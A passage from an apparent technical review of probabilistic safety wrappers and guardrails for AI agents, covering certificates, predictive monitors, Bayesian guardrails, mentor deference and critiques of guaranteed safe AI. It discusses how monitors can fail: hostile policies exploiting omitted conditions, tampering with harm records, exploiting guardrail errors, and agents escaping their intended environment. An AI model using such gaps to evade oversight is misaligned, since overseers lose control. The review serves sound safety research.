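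The certificate was thus eight times the true worst case, mostly because data were limited. For the same wrapper, the certified risk was 0.189 with 3,000 logged runs, which would have exceeded the budget, and 0.023 with 120,000. With forty times as much data, the excess over the true risk shrank by a factor of about 13, compared with the factor of about six expected from theory. The caution also made the wrapper more restrictive, since discarding the surplus outcomes roughly doubled the share of actions it forbade.

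One successful wrapper provides little evidence about δ, which describes how often unrepresentative logs produce a false certificate. Baheri and Wei therefore drew 100 new sets of logs at each of two sizes and built a wrapper from each.

| Logged runs per set | Average certified risk | Average true worst-case risk | Sets in which the true risk was within both certificate and budget |
|---|---|---|---|
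| 2,500 | 0.076 | 0.002 | 100 of 100 |
| 12,000 | 0.074 | 0.008 | 100 of 100 |

The true risk rises with more data because the search can then admit more actions within the same budget. A hundred successes out of a hundred are consistent with any failure rate up to about 3%. Failures are probably much rarer than the 5% that δ allowed, because the certificates lie far above the true risks. The grid was built to satisfy the four assumptions, so the tests support the mathematics and the code but don't show whether the assumptions hold for a real agent.

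### When the predicates leave something out

The first assumption is the most fragile, because engineers can easily overlook a fact that matters. Baheri and Wei calculate what an omission costs. Suppose that, for the same state and action, different histories can change the probabilities of the next state by up to η, measured in the same way as the radius. Adding η to every radius restores the guarantee, and it raises the certified risk by at most

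Tη/2

because each of the T calls can shift up to η/2 more probability towards harm.

This leaves little tolerance. In the grid, the certified risk of 0.072 was 0.028 below the budget. With 16 steps, η could be at most 0.0035 before the worst-case addition pushed the risk over the budget. An omission may have a much smaller effect in practice, since the formula assumes the worst case at every step.

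Baheri and Wei propose a test for such omissions. For each state and action with enough data, they check whether the probabilities of the next state also depend on the previous state. If they do, the predicates omit something relevant. They also report the largest difference they find and compare it with those that appear when the previous states are shuffled at random.

| Environment | Combinations with detected dependence | Largest difference | Limit for chance differences |
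|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0 of 160 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Sandbox | 0 of 15 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Sandbox without the confirmation predicate | 4 of 7 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

The test detected the deliberate omission in the last row, so it can show that a choice of predicates is wrong. Passing the test doesn't show that a choice is right, because it covers only situations that occur in the logs and misses any dependence on events before the previous state. The test is also much too coarse for the tolerance just calculated. The grid has no hidden memory, so its 0.14 is all noise, and it is forty times the η that would use up the budget.

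Accounting for more of the history makes the measured differences larger but leaves less data for each comparison, so the test detects fewer differences. When Baheri and Wei also accounted for the previous action, the largest difference in the incomplete sandbox rose from 0.18 to 0.63, but the number of detections fell from four to two. In the grid, no combination had enough data left to test.

### Predicting one agent's behaviour instead

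Logs can also be used to predict what a particular agent will do. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) observe in *ProbGuard* that a monitor with fixed rules often reacts too late. For example, a rule against collisions is of little use once a car can no longer brake in time. Their system estimates the chance of future harm and intervenes early enough to prevent it.

Like Baheri and Wei, they reduce each situation to a list of predicates and count transitions between the resulting states. But their model is a Markov chain without actions, so it gives only the probability of moving from each state to the next while the agent behaves as usual. In one household example, a fork is outside a microwave that is switched off. The microwave came on in 31 of the 184 recorded transitions out of that state, or 17%. This figure depends on the agent's habits as well as on the kitchen, so the chain would be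 wrong for a language model that switched the microwave on more often.

The two methods also treat missing data differently. Wang and colleagues' chain gives a best guess of the chance of harm, while Baheri and Wei's certificate gives an upper bound. Wang and colleagues add a small constant to the count of every transition that is possible in principle, so that none has a probability of zero. Suppose the constant is 1 and an action-free transition can end in two ways, one of them harmful. After 1,000 harmless outcomes, the estimated chance of harm is 1 in 1,002, or 0.1%, where Baheri and Wei's radius would allow 6.7%. With no data, the estimate is 50%, while Baheri and Wei would assume 100%.

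During a run, the monitor looks up the chance of eventually reaching an unsafe state and intervenes if that chance exceeds a threshold θ. It can stop the agent, consult the user, ask the language model to reconsider, or carry out a preset action such as slowing down. The lookup takes at most 30 milliseconds for household agents and about 100 milliseconds for driving.

The first version of the paper compared several settings on household tasks, along with AgentSpec, an earlier rule-based monitor by some of the same researchers.

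| Monitor | Runs that became unsafe | Runs that completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| AgentSpec | 19.8% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent at θ = 0.1 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Stop the agent at θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent at θ = 0.7 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Ask the model to reconsider at θ = 0.1 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The abstract of the revised version reports up to 65.37% less unsafe behaviour and up to 80.4% task completion. These figures match what we get by comparing the last row with the first, so 80.4% is a share of the original completion rate, not of all tasks. Prediction did not always beat fixed rules. With θ at 0.5, stopping the agent was less safe and less successful than using AgentSpec.

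In seven driving scenarios built from known violations, the monitor predicted every violation at θ = 0.3, between 0.77 and 38.66 seconds in advance. At θ = 0.7 it predicted only one, 0.35 seconds in advance. The long warnings are less impressive than they look, because a threshold of 0.3 can also trigger alarms in less dangerous states. In a scenario where a car turns left across traffic, the chain's estimated probability of an eventual collision is 47% when the car is almost stationary with nothing ahead, 42% when it is moving with nothing ahead, and 57% when it is moving and a vehicle with right of way is ahead. All three states trigger an alarm at 0.3. Raising the threshold to 0.5 limits the alarm to the third state but cuts the warning time from 23.87 seconds to 1.76.

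Wang and colleagues prove a guarantee on the accuracy of the prediction. If the chain is estimated from enough data, then with probability at least 1 − δ the predicted chance of staying safe is within ε of the true one. In the first version's example, with ten states, ε = 0.05 and δ = 1%, a state whose most common transition occurs 20% of the time needs about 1,090 recorded transitions. The revised version multiplies its requirement by (1.1B)², where B measures how strongly small errors in the chain can affect the long-run prediction. If B is 5, this factor is about 30.

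Accurate predictions do not by themselves limit the risk that remains after the monitor intervenes, because θ determines only when the monitor acts, and the outcome then depends on what the agent does next. When the monitor asked the model to reconsider at θ = 0.1, 14.1% of runs still became unsafe. Ray classes ProbGuard as a predictive monitor and argues that, for all such systems, logs from unmonitored runs may not show how the monitored agent will behave once a block changes what it proposes later.

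Baheri and Wei's safety bound still holds despite this objection, because it covers the worst admitted policy and therefore anything a model might propose after a refusal. The objection does apply to predictions of how often the wrapped agent will finish its task, since a model may find another route or keep repeating the forbidden call until the wrapper halts it.

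## Assuming the worst of the plausible models

Baheri and Wei's certificate assumes the worst probabilities consistent with the logs, but only within one description of the environment, and Berdoz and Wattenhofer's wrapper depends on a single world model. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) start from the premise that no single model should be trusted that much. Their wrapper, called a guardrail, keeps many rival hypotheses about the world and blocks an action if its probability of harm is too high under any sufficiently plausible hypothesis.

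They compare this to a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. A majority vote fails if that member is in the minority. If the committee instead uses the highest risk estimate from any member, the true risk cannot be higher than that estimate. Some theories are much more plausible than others, so the guardrail needs a rule for which members to include.

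### How evidence changes the weights

Each hypothesis is a complete world model, which gives a probability to any sequence of observations and to harm after any proposed action. It starts with a prior weight. Bayes' rule then multiplies that weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the data, and rescales the results so that all the weights add up to one:

P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) × P(D | τ), for a hypothesis τ and data D

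Suppose three biologists disagree about how often a depleted fish stock collapses during a closed season. One says never, one says 1% of the time and one says 10%, and their hypotheses start with equal weights. Twenty closed seasons then pass without a collapse. The probability of this is 1, 0.82 and 0.12 under the three hypotheses, so their weights become 52%, 42% and 6%. The guardrail may still have to consider the 10% hypothesis despite its low weight.

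Hypotheses can also disagree about what counts as harm. Bengio and colleagues require developers only to build a process that produces information about harm, not to write down a safety rule. Bengio and colleagues leave building that process to future work.

### How implausible a hypothesis can be and still count

Suppose three hypotheses have the following weights given the evidence so far, and each predicts a different risk for a proposed action.

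| Hypothesis | Weight | Probability of harm | Weight × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.0045 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.0090 |

The average risk is the sum of the last column, 0.0144, or 1.44%. A wrapper that used this average with a 2% limit would admit the action.

The guardrail instead ranks the hypotheses by weight and sets a cut-off α (unrelated to Berdoz and Wattenhofer's margin). A hypothesis counts if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every hypothesis ranked above it. The ratio of these two weights is 0.09/0.99, or 1/11, for B and 0.01 for C. The cautious estimate is the highest risk among the hypotheses that count.

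| Cut-off α | Hypotheses that count | Cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1/11 | A | 0.001 |
| Above 0.01, up to 1/11 | A and B | 0.05 |
| 0.01 or lower | A, B and C | 0.9 |

A high cut-off can make the "cautious" estimate lower than the average, so the method is not always safer than averaging. Lowering the cut-off can let a hypothesis that is 99% likely to be false determine the estimate.

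### What the theorems guarantee

Bengio and colleagues first consider independent observations from a fixed distribution. The guardrail can then pick the hypothesis with the largest product of weight and harm probability, and use that hypothesis's harm probability as its estimate. In the example it picks C, so the estimate is 0.9. They prove that, after enough data, this estimate is never below the true harm probability.

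The proof uses a 1949 theorem by Joseph Doob, from which it follows that the true hypothesis eventually outweighs every other one for good. Let t be the true hypothesis and m the one that the guardrail picks. Then

weight(t) × harm(m) ≥ weight(m) × harm(m) ≥ weight(t) × harm(t)

The first step holds because t has the largest weight, and the second because m has the largest product. Dividing by weight(t) gives harm(m) ≥ harm(t). The theorem does not specify how much data is enough, so nobody can tell whether the guarantee has started to apply.

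An agent's observations are not independent, since its actions affect what it sees next. With dependent data, the true hypothesis may never have the highest weight, but with probability at least 1 − δ, its weight never falls below δ times its prior weight.

To see why, suppose a coin is fair, and we give equal weight to that hypothesis and to one that predicts 90% heads. The reciprocal of the true hypothesis's weight starts at 2, then rises to 2.8 after heads or falls to 1.2 after tails, which averages 2. In general, this reciprocal never rises on average. By an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939, such a quantity has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share price. If the price had more than a δ chance of multiplying by 1/δ, an investor could expect a profit by buying the share and selling it after that rise, which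 is impossible when the price never rises on average.

If α is less than δ times the true hypothesis's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, that hypothesis always counts as plausible and the cautious estimate is at least the true risk. The same δ covers every moment and every proposed action, so a hostile policy gains nothing by searching for an action whose risk the guardrail underestimates. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's δ, by contrast, covers one action in one state.

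Choosing α is difficult. With δ at 5% and three hypotheses that started with equal weights, α has to be below 0.0167. A cut-off of 0.015 is low enough and gives an estimate of 0.05 in the example. If the true hypothesis started with a weight of only 10%, α has to be below 0.005, so C is included and the estimate is 0.9. With a million equally weighted hypotheses, α has to be below 0.00000005. A broader set of hypotheses is more likely to include the true one, but the guardrail then has to take far less plausible ones into account. Designers don't know which hypothesis is true, so they have to guess its prior weight, and the guarantee fails without warning if they guess too high.

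### An exploding slot machine

The experiment uses a slot machine with ten arms. Ten yes-or-no features describe each arm, and a hidden list determines which of them add to the payout. The agent starts by giving equal weight to all 1,024 possible lists. Each payout also contains random noise. If a payout exceeds a threshold, set at about the average payout of a typical best arm, the machine explodes and the game ends. The most profitable arms are therefore the most dangerous, much as profit can conflict with safety. A game lasts at most 25 pulls.

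The researchers ran 10,000 games with each of several guardrails.

- One guardrail cheated by using the true risk. It almost eliminated explosions when the limit per pull was low enough, but explosions were common with a limit of 10%. As the paper points out, 25 pulls at that risk would cause an explosion in 93% of games.
- Another used the average risk. It prevented all explosions at low limits but allowed many at higher ones, and it generally earned less than the cheating guardrail.
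- The cautious guardrail for dependent data rarely blocked anything when α was close to 1, so explosions were frequent. When α was close to 0, it blocked almost everything and earned little. In between, it performed about as well as the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse.
- The rule for independent data, which the researchers used even though its assumptions did not hold, was about as restrictive as the cautious guardrail with a low α.

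The prior weight of each hypothesis is 1/1,024, so the theorem gives no guarantee unless α is below about 0.001, and a 95% guarantee requires α below 0.00005. The middle settings, where the agent can still earn a reasonable amount, are well outside that range.

At larger values of α, the estimate equaled or exceeded the true risk much more often than the theorem required, but most of those cases involved less dangerous arms. For arms with a 50% chance of an explosion, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk. Bengio describes these tests in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* as toy settings in which the Bayesian calculations can be exact.

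### Difficulties that remain

Exact calculations would not be possible in real applications. Bengio and colleagues list two open problems, computing the weights and searching for a cautious hypothesis at every decision. A full theory of the world may also be too large to handle, so they suggest using partial explanations, like the stories people tell about what might go wrong. They expect to train neural networks to estimate the weights and risks quickly. The theorems do not cover the possibility that the policy could then learn to exploit the networks' errors.

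The guarantee also requires the truth to be among the hypotheses. Suppose a coin is fair and heads is the harmful outcome, but the guardrail's only hypotheses are 60% heads and 40% heads. Once there have been 12 more tails than heads, the 60% hypothesis has a weight of less than 0.01. A guardrail with α at 0.01 then estimates the risk at 40%, although the true risk is 50%. Tails is certain to get that far ahead eventually, and a lower α only delays the underestimate.

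Tampering with records of harm is another danger. One hypothesis might predict when harm occurs, and another when someone records it. While the records are accurate, the two make identical predictions, so no evidence can separate them. If the records become false, the evidence favours the second hypothesis, and a policy that can hide harm will look safe. The paper therefore treats tampering itself as harm. If α is low enough, both hypotheses are still among the plausible models before the first failure, so the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

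Overcaution may be the hardest problem to avoid. If a false hypothesis gives a harmless action a 90% risk of harm, it loses nine-tenths of its weight relative to the truth each time someone takes the action and no harm follows. A few trials would be enough to dismiss it. But the guardrail blocks the action as long as the hypothesis is considered plausible, so those trials may never happen. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour.

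### Deferring to a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, had already designed an agent with a mentor, either a human or a policy that people trust. The agent collects world models, starting with the most plausible, until their combined weight exceeds β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward across those models. In the example above, the agent would consider A and B if β were 0.95, and also C if β were 0.99.

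At each step, the agent randomly draws a world model and a model of the mentor, with probabilities proportional to their weights. If the mentor's expected reward under those models is sufficiently higher than the agent's worst-case expected reward, the agent lets the mentor choose the action. It also lets the mentor choose if its worst-case expected reward is zero whatever it does.

Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. For any such event, there is a double of the true world model that makes the same predictions until the event occurs, and then predicts zero reward forever. No evidence can count against the double before the event. If β is high enough, the double stays among the models that the agent considers, so causing the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then prefers any action with a better worst case, or defers if there is none. The chance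 that it ever causes the event for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

(1 − β) / (prior weight of the double)

The designers don't need to describe the event in advance, or even be able to recognise it, which is a considerable advantage over listing bad states.

However, the agent must be extremely pessimistic. If the double's prior weight is one in a million, a 5% bound requires β to be at least 0.99999995. Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor could act alone for a while, so that the true model and its doubles gain weight before the agent takes over. The theorem also applies to good events, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid an unprecedented disaster may also avoid an unprecedented cure. Once the mentor has caused an event, the theorem does not protect against the agent repeating it.

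The agent can still improve on its mentor in familiar situations. If the mentor chooses heads or tails at random and heads gives twice as much reward, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent gets at least as much reward as the mentor and almost never defers to it. They give no limit on how long this takes, and they concede that the calculations are intractable unless the set of models is very simple.

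### Asking for help before an irreversible mistake

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, do without Bayesian weights. Their learner sees a new situation in each of T rounds and either acts or asks a mentor, who demonstrates an action. The payoff of an action is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of all the payoffs is the chance of avoiding it altogether. They measure the learner by its regret:

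regret = (product of the mentor's payoffs) − (product of the learner's payoffs)

The learner never sees the payoffs, since nobody observes the probability of a disaster that did not happen. It assumes local generalisation, which means that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The loss in safety is at most a constant L times the distance between the situations.

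This assumption is not enough by itself. The researchers prove that if the learner asks the mentor in a shrinking share of rounds, its worst-case regret approaches 1 as T grows. In the worst case, the learner is then almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

For example, suppose the range of possible situations is divided into 10,000 sections, each with one safe action and one slightly risky one. With L at 1, a wrong choice carries at most a one in 20,000 chance of catastrophe. If the learner faces a million rounds, asks 1,000 times and otherwise guesses, it never gets an answer for at least 9,000 sections. Each wrong guess in these sections adds little risk, but together they leave the learner only about a one in 80,000 chance of survival.

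The positive result requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The algorithm limits the number of mistakes by learning which policy in the class fits the mentor's answers. It limits the harm from each mistake by asking for help whenever the current situation is too far from any in which the mentor demonstrated the proposed action. Both the regret and the share of rounds in which the algorithm asks for help then approach zero, but how quickly depends heavily on n, the number of features that describe a situation. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds for a million rounds scale as follows.

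| Features | Regret, T^(−1/(2n+1)) | Share of rounds with a question, T^(−1/(4n+2)) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.14 | 37% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% |

With ten features, halving the regret takes about two million times as many rounds. The algorithm may do better in practice, but the theorem is of little use for a complicated environment.

The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so the learner may cause a catastrophe if the mentor would. Plaut and colleagues respond that it may be better to avoid applications with no mentor that is almost always safe. This is a sensible rule for a surgical robot, but no government has such a mentor for economic policy.

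Their 2024 model covers catastrophe but not actions that permanently change later situations in other ways. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to Markov decision processes with irreversible changes and infinitely many states. They prove that both the total loss of reward and the number of requests for help grow more slowly than the number of steps.

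### Measuring a new policy against a trusted one

A trusted policy can also supply data for testing a new one. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with logs from a policy known to be safe and a new policy that may perform better. It uses each policy's known action probabilities to reweight the logged outcomes and estimate the new policy's risk.

Suppose that when the stock is healthy, a trusted fishery policy sets a small quota 90% of the time and a large one 10% of the time. A new policy sets the small quota 20% of the time and the large one 80% of the time. Depletion, the bad outcome, follows a small quota 5% of the time and a large one 30% of the time. Each logged large quota gets a weight of 0.8/0.1, or 8, and each small one gets 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. The reweighted risk of depletion is 25%, compared with 7.5% for the trusted policy.

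If the authority tolerates a 15% risk, it can limit how far the new policy departs from the trusted one. Suppose it caps the probability of each action at 4/3 of the trusted policy's probability, then rescales. The result is 60% small quotas and 40% large ones, with a risk of exactly 15%. Raising the cap would move the result away from the trusted policy and toward the new one.

With limited data, choosing the highest cap that looks safe is risky, because it favours caps whose risk the data happen to understate. Prinster and colleagues therefore test caps from safest to most aggressive, add a margin for the unknown next outcome, and require every cap up to the chosen one to pass. This is a form of conformal calibration, which uses past cases to set a limit that holds on average for the next comparable case. At run time, a wrapper draws proposals and rejects some at random so that the accepted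 actions have the right probabilities.

The guarantee holds for a finite amount of data and needs no world model, but it requires a stable environment, a bounded measure of harm and a calibration that changes little if one data point differs. It limits the average loss but not the worst case. If the trusted policy never takes an action, the logs contain no evidence about that action, so its probability stays at zero under any cap. Prinster and colleagues tested the method on medical question answering, active learning and the design of biological molecules. In the molecule task, moderate caution improved the results because the policy wasted fewer tests on infeasible designs.

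The reference policy must be trustworthy. Developers of language models also penalise departures from a base policy, but that policy only predicts text. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* that this penalty may rule out very little when the base policy is a Bayesian predictor, because such a predictor, when uncertain, gives some probability to many actions that the person it imitates would never take.

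### Bengio's guardrail programme in 2026

Yoshua Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build a "Scientist AI" that can serve as a guardrail for other systems. If neural networks estimate the risks, the guardrail is itself a black box and could give dishonest answers. LawZero's *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) addresses this problem. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the proposed training rewards explanations of the data and never the real-world effects of an answer, so the predictor has no incentive to manipulate anyone. The training also teaches the system to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it can learn from human writing without adopting the writers' aims.

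The paper's formal argument is that a dangerous predictor would have to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many answers, which the training penalises. LawZero says the argument rests on assumptions and does not cover deliberate misuse, larger agents built around the predictor, or one-off honest mistakes, which can be as harmful to a wrapper as lies. The 2024 bounds address honest uncertainty, but only if the calculations are exact, so a trained guardrail would still need a margin for its own errors.

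In April 2026, Bengio discussed an extension of the design with the podcast host Rob Wiblin. Bengio believes the same predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Wiblin reports that critics doubt the approach would be so technically solid in practice and fear it will arrive too late to matter. LawZero has since secured 300 million Canadian dollars from the Canadian and German governments, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. It plans to spend the money on a larger research team, an office in Berlin and its own computing infrastructure in Canada.

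## The case that such guarantees fail outside closed settings

Bengio's guardrail works only if its hypotheses include the true one, and every other method so far has a similar condition. Each guarantee depends on how accurately someone has described the world. Most sceptics accept the theorems but doubt that anyone can describe a society, or any other open setting, accurately enough for the theorems to apply.

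### An error that nobody can measure

The margin in Berdoz and Wattenhofer's wrapper depends on d, the largest divergence between the true probabilities and the model's. Computing d exactly requires the true probabilities. Berdoz and Wattenhofer suggest using a conservative estimate instead, but they don't explain where a society would get one.

A government could not gather enough data to set d from the model's past record, which is the obvious source. In the worked example with γ at 0.5, the wrapper blocked everything once d exceeded about 0.0033, a value that allows an error of roughly four percentage points on a fair coin. Confirming with 95% confidence that such a probability is within four points of the model's figure takes about 600 independent trials of the same action in the same state. A government that sets one budget a year would need 600 years to run them, and no two of those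 years would count as the same state, because a state in this framework describes every citizen and their surroundings. The value of d must also cover states and actions that nobody has tried.

A model can also fit the records well and still be badly wrong. Suppose ruin follows a certain decision one time in a hundred, and the model puts the chance at 1%. If ruin is random, the model is exactly right and d is zero. But if ruin is certain under some condition that the model omits, and that condition holds 1% of the time, the records would look the same, while the divergence in those states would be ln(1/0.01), or 4.6, more than a thousand times the limit. This matters most when the policy has information the wrapper lacks. A hostile policy that recognised the condition could propose the decision only when ruin was certain, and a wrapper with a 5% limit would allow it.

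An authority could instead ask several research groups for models and use the disagreement between the models as the estimate, but this fails if all the groups overlook the same hazard. The authority could also give every conceivable outcome a small minimum probability, which keeps d finite but not necessarily small. If the model gives one chance in 10,000 to an event whose true chance is one in 100, the divergence is 0.036, eleven times the limit.

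Societies also react to the decisions that a model informs. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, gives the example of predictive policing, from work by Ensign and colleagues. A system sends more officers to one district, the officers observe more crime there, and the new observations lead the system to send still more. This loop can escalate even if officers accurately record the crime they observe. The resulting forecast record would appear to confirm the model.

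### The reply from guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, offer the most developed answer. They want AI systems in critical roles to come with three components: a world model, a safety specification that describes mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that uses the model to prove that the system meets the specification or to bound how well it does. The AI system can remain a black box, so the scheme allows for a wrapper. The model must cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err toward overestimating danger.

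Their case for models draws on the history of engineering. They report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. They also show how testing can mislead. A self-driving car may cover a million miles safely, after which other drivers get used to it and drive more aggressively around it. This is as much a problem for a world model as for a test, since both have to anticipate how people will adapt, a difficulty that the bridge example doesn't involve.

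Critics object that the world is too complex to model, and proponents reply that a model should include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Over 100 steps, this lower bound is about 90% if ε is 0.1% and 37% if ε is 1%. The calculation is correct, but it adds another error rate, ε, that someone has to justify.

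They also argue that an AI system can carry out a complicated and dangerous plan only if the world is predictable enough for the plan to work, in which case an adequate model must be possible. This argument is somewhat persuasive for a scheming superintelligence, but much less so for harm that requires no prediction, such as an incompetent government wrecking an economy. Even where a good model is possible, it may exist only inside the black box, where nobody can audit it.

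Their best reply is that the objection applies to every safety method. All of them rest on beliefs about the world, and a model at least makes those beliefs explicit. If no model is accurate enough to establish that a system is safe, then presumably nothing else can either. That seems right, but an authority can also decline to delegate the decision. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's wrapper in effect does the same when d is large, because it then blocks everything. If the authority estimates d honestly, the guarantee for a society is therefore more likely to be useless than false. The danger is that an authority that wants a working system will underestimate d.

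*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defence of the programme, names two critiques as the most substantive. One is a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. In the other, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson objects that advocates mostly expect proofs of a 0% failure rate for complex software in the physical world. Martinez Suñe answers that the specification can include probabilities of harm, so the aim is a quantifiable risk. This is a fair account of the 2024 paper, but those probabilities still have to come from the model.

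One commenter on the same post calls it "risible" to claim that useful overestimates of danger are feasible, and adds that run-time monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. The second remark is unfair because these guarantees are conditional, and monitoring is a way to check whether the conditions still hold. Dalrymple and colleagues want people to be able to audit or monitor the model during operation.

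The first remark is harder to answer where people are involved. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and understandable. They suggest a model that allows each person a set of possible behaviours, with a proof that covers all of them. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone would do this for human psychology. Suppose skippers in the fishery may ignore the quota and take anything up to the largest catch. A model that allows for this has to give every depleted year a 50% chance of collapse, even when the season is closed, so the proof would be sound but no action could pass it.

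Dalrymple and colleagues partly accept this. They rank world models from level 0, which is no model, to level 5, where the proof holds in every possible world. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1, and causal models that human experts have fully audited are at level 3. They say the greatest rigour will not be available for social phenomena, and that people may be unable to write an accurate enough model of the world economy by hand. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety among its research directions but describes sound world models as still "challenging to construct".

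### Proofs that safety is out of reach

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) makes the more sweeping claim that mathematics rules out AI that is both safe and highly capable. Yao starts from the apparent paradox that developers use machine learning because they cannot write down all the rules for acting in the real world, but could teach a system to be safe only if they knew all those rules. Several theorems are meant to confirm this. They are about the policy, so whether they also apply to a wrapper has to be checked separately.

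One theorem states that the safe policies have measure zero among all the policies a neural network can represent. They occupy no volume, like a line drawn on a square, so a policy picked at random will almost surely be unsafe. The proof has a gap. It assumes that a policy's safety margin changes continuously with the network's parameters, but then a policy with more than the required margin stays safe under any sufficiently small change, so it lies in a region of safe policies that does have volume. Also, in Yao's own experiment, 186 of 50,000 random linear policies (0.372%) met a slightly looser standard, a hazard probability below 1%.

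Even if the theorem were true, it would not matter much for a wrapper. In the fishery with ω at 50, safe policies do have measure zero, because a safe policy must give both quotas a probability of exactly zero when the stock is depleted. A policy with randomly chosen probabilities would almost never do this. But the wrapper does not need to search for a safe policy, because it can make nearly any policy safe by setting those two probabilities to zero.

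Yao also proves a theorem about verification. One bad input is enough to prove a policy unsafe, but proving it safe may require ruling out every possible input, and no known method is always much faster than trying them all. The hardest problems of this type are called coNP-complete, and Yao shows that verification is one of them. The proof turns a logical formula into a policy that acts safely on inputs that make the formula true and unsafely on inputs that make it false. The policy is safe only if the formula is true for every input, and checking that is a classic coNP-complete problem.

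Yao says that the result still holds if some error is tolerated, but the proof covers only tolerances below 2^(−m), where m is the input length in bits. For a 100-bit input, that is less than one in 10³⁰. A tester needs only 299 random trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate on random inputs is below 1%, however long the inputs are. Yao has a good objection to random testing, which is that a capable system does not meet random inputs because it seeks out the edge cases that serve its goals.

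Yao's argument is a much weaker objection to a wrapper, because a wrapper never has to decide whether the policy is safe on every input. In Yao's construction, the wrapper could block the unsafe action when the policy proposes it, without knowing anything about the formula. The hidden triggers that Yao builds from cryptography would remain in the policy, but any action they set off would still have to pass the wrapper.

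This works only if the wrapper can recognise unsafe actions, which computational limits can again prevent. If the proposed action is to run a program, its effects depend on everything the program might do. Großmann cites a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that, for sufficiently expressive systems, no procedure can always decide at run time whether an action will cause harm. Großmann also stresses that such results concern the worst case and do not rule out such a procedure for restricted systems. A wrapper also does not have to decide every case. It can allow only the actions it can prove harmless and block the rest, including many that would have been harmless.

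Yao's argument about data is the strongest of the three. A disaster with a one-in-a-million chance per use takes about three million uses to observe even once with 95% probability, and nobody wants to let disasters happen to collect data. A wrapper such as Baheri and Wei's does not need examples of disasters, since it treats unfamiliar actions as dangerous and learns from harmless uses. But showing with 95% confidence that a familiar action carries a risk below one in a million also takes about three million harmless uses under the same conditions. A finance ministry will never set that many budgets, though a busy server may delete that many temporary files in a day.

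Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, reaches a related conclusion by studying how much people and AI systems must communicate before they roughly agree on a set of objectives. When there are many possible states, a limited number of samples will miss rare states with high losses, and in the worst case the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of states. Wrappers can work without such an agreement, so Nayebi's theorems don't apply to them directly. The resulting advice to concentrate on the parts of the state space that matter most for safety, instead of covering everything evenly, still applies. For a wrapper, that means focusing data and computation on the few actions that nobody can undo.

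The problem gets worse as a system makes more decisions. Yao calculates that a system with an error rate of one in a billion, making a thousand decisions a second, would fail about once every 11.6 days. A wrapper that limits the risk of each decision separately has the same problem, because the total risk still grows with the number of decisions.

### Actions that are not on the list

A wrapper's guarantee covers only the actions on a list. A society can choose which decisions go on the list, but that determines only what the agent is permitted to do. If the fishery policy also writes the annual report that ministers read before renewing its mandate, it can influence them in a way that checks on quotas won't catch.

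OpenAI reported in the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that its own agents were behind the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The attack showed that agents can reach systems outside the environment their developers intended. In such a case, a certificate for the intended environment could be mathematically correct and still cover none of the damage.

The natural reply is to put the wrapper at a point that every effect must pass through, such as the boundary between a computer and its network, and to block anything not on the list. The overall risk then includes the chance that this barrier fails. If the certificate allows a 1% risk of harm and the agent has a 2% chance of getting past the barrier, the total risk is at most 3%. The 1% comes from a calculation, but the 2% has to come from security testing and may rise whenever a more capable model replaces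 the old one. The overall guarantee therefore still depends on how capable the policy is, even though the certificate covers every policy behind the wrapper.

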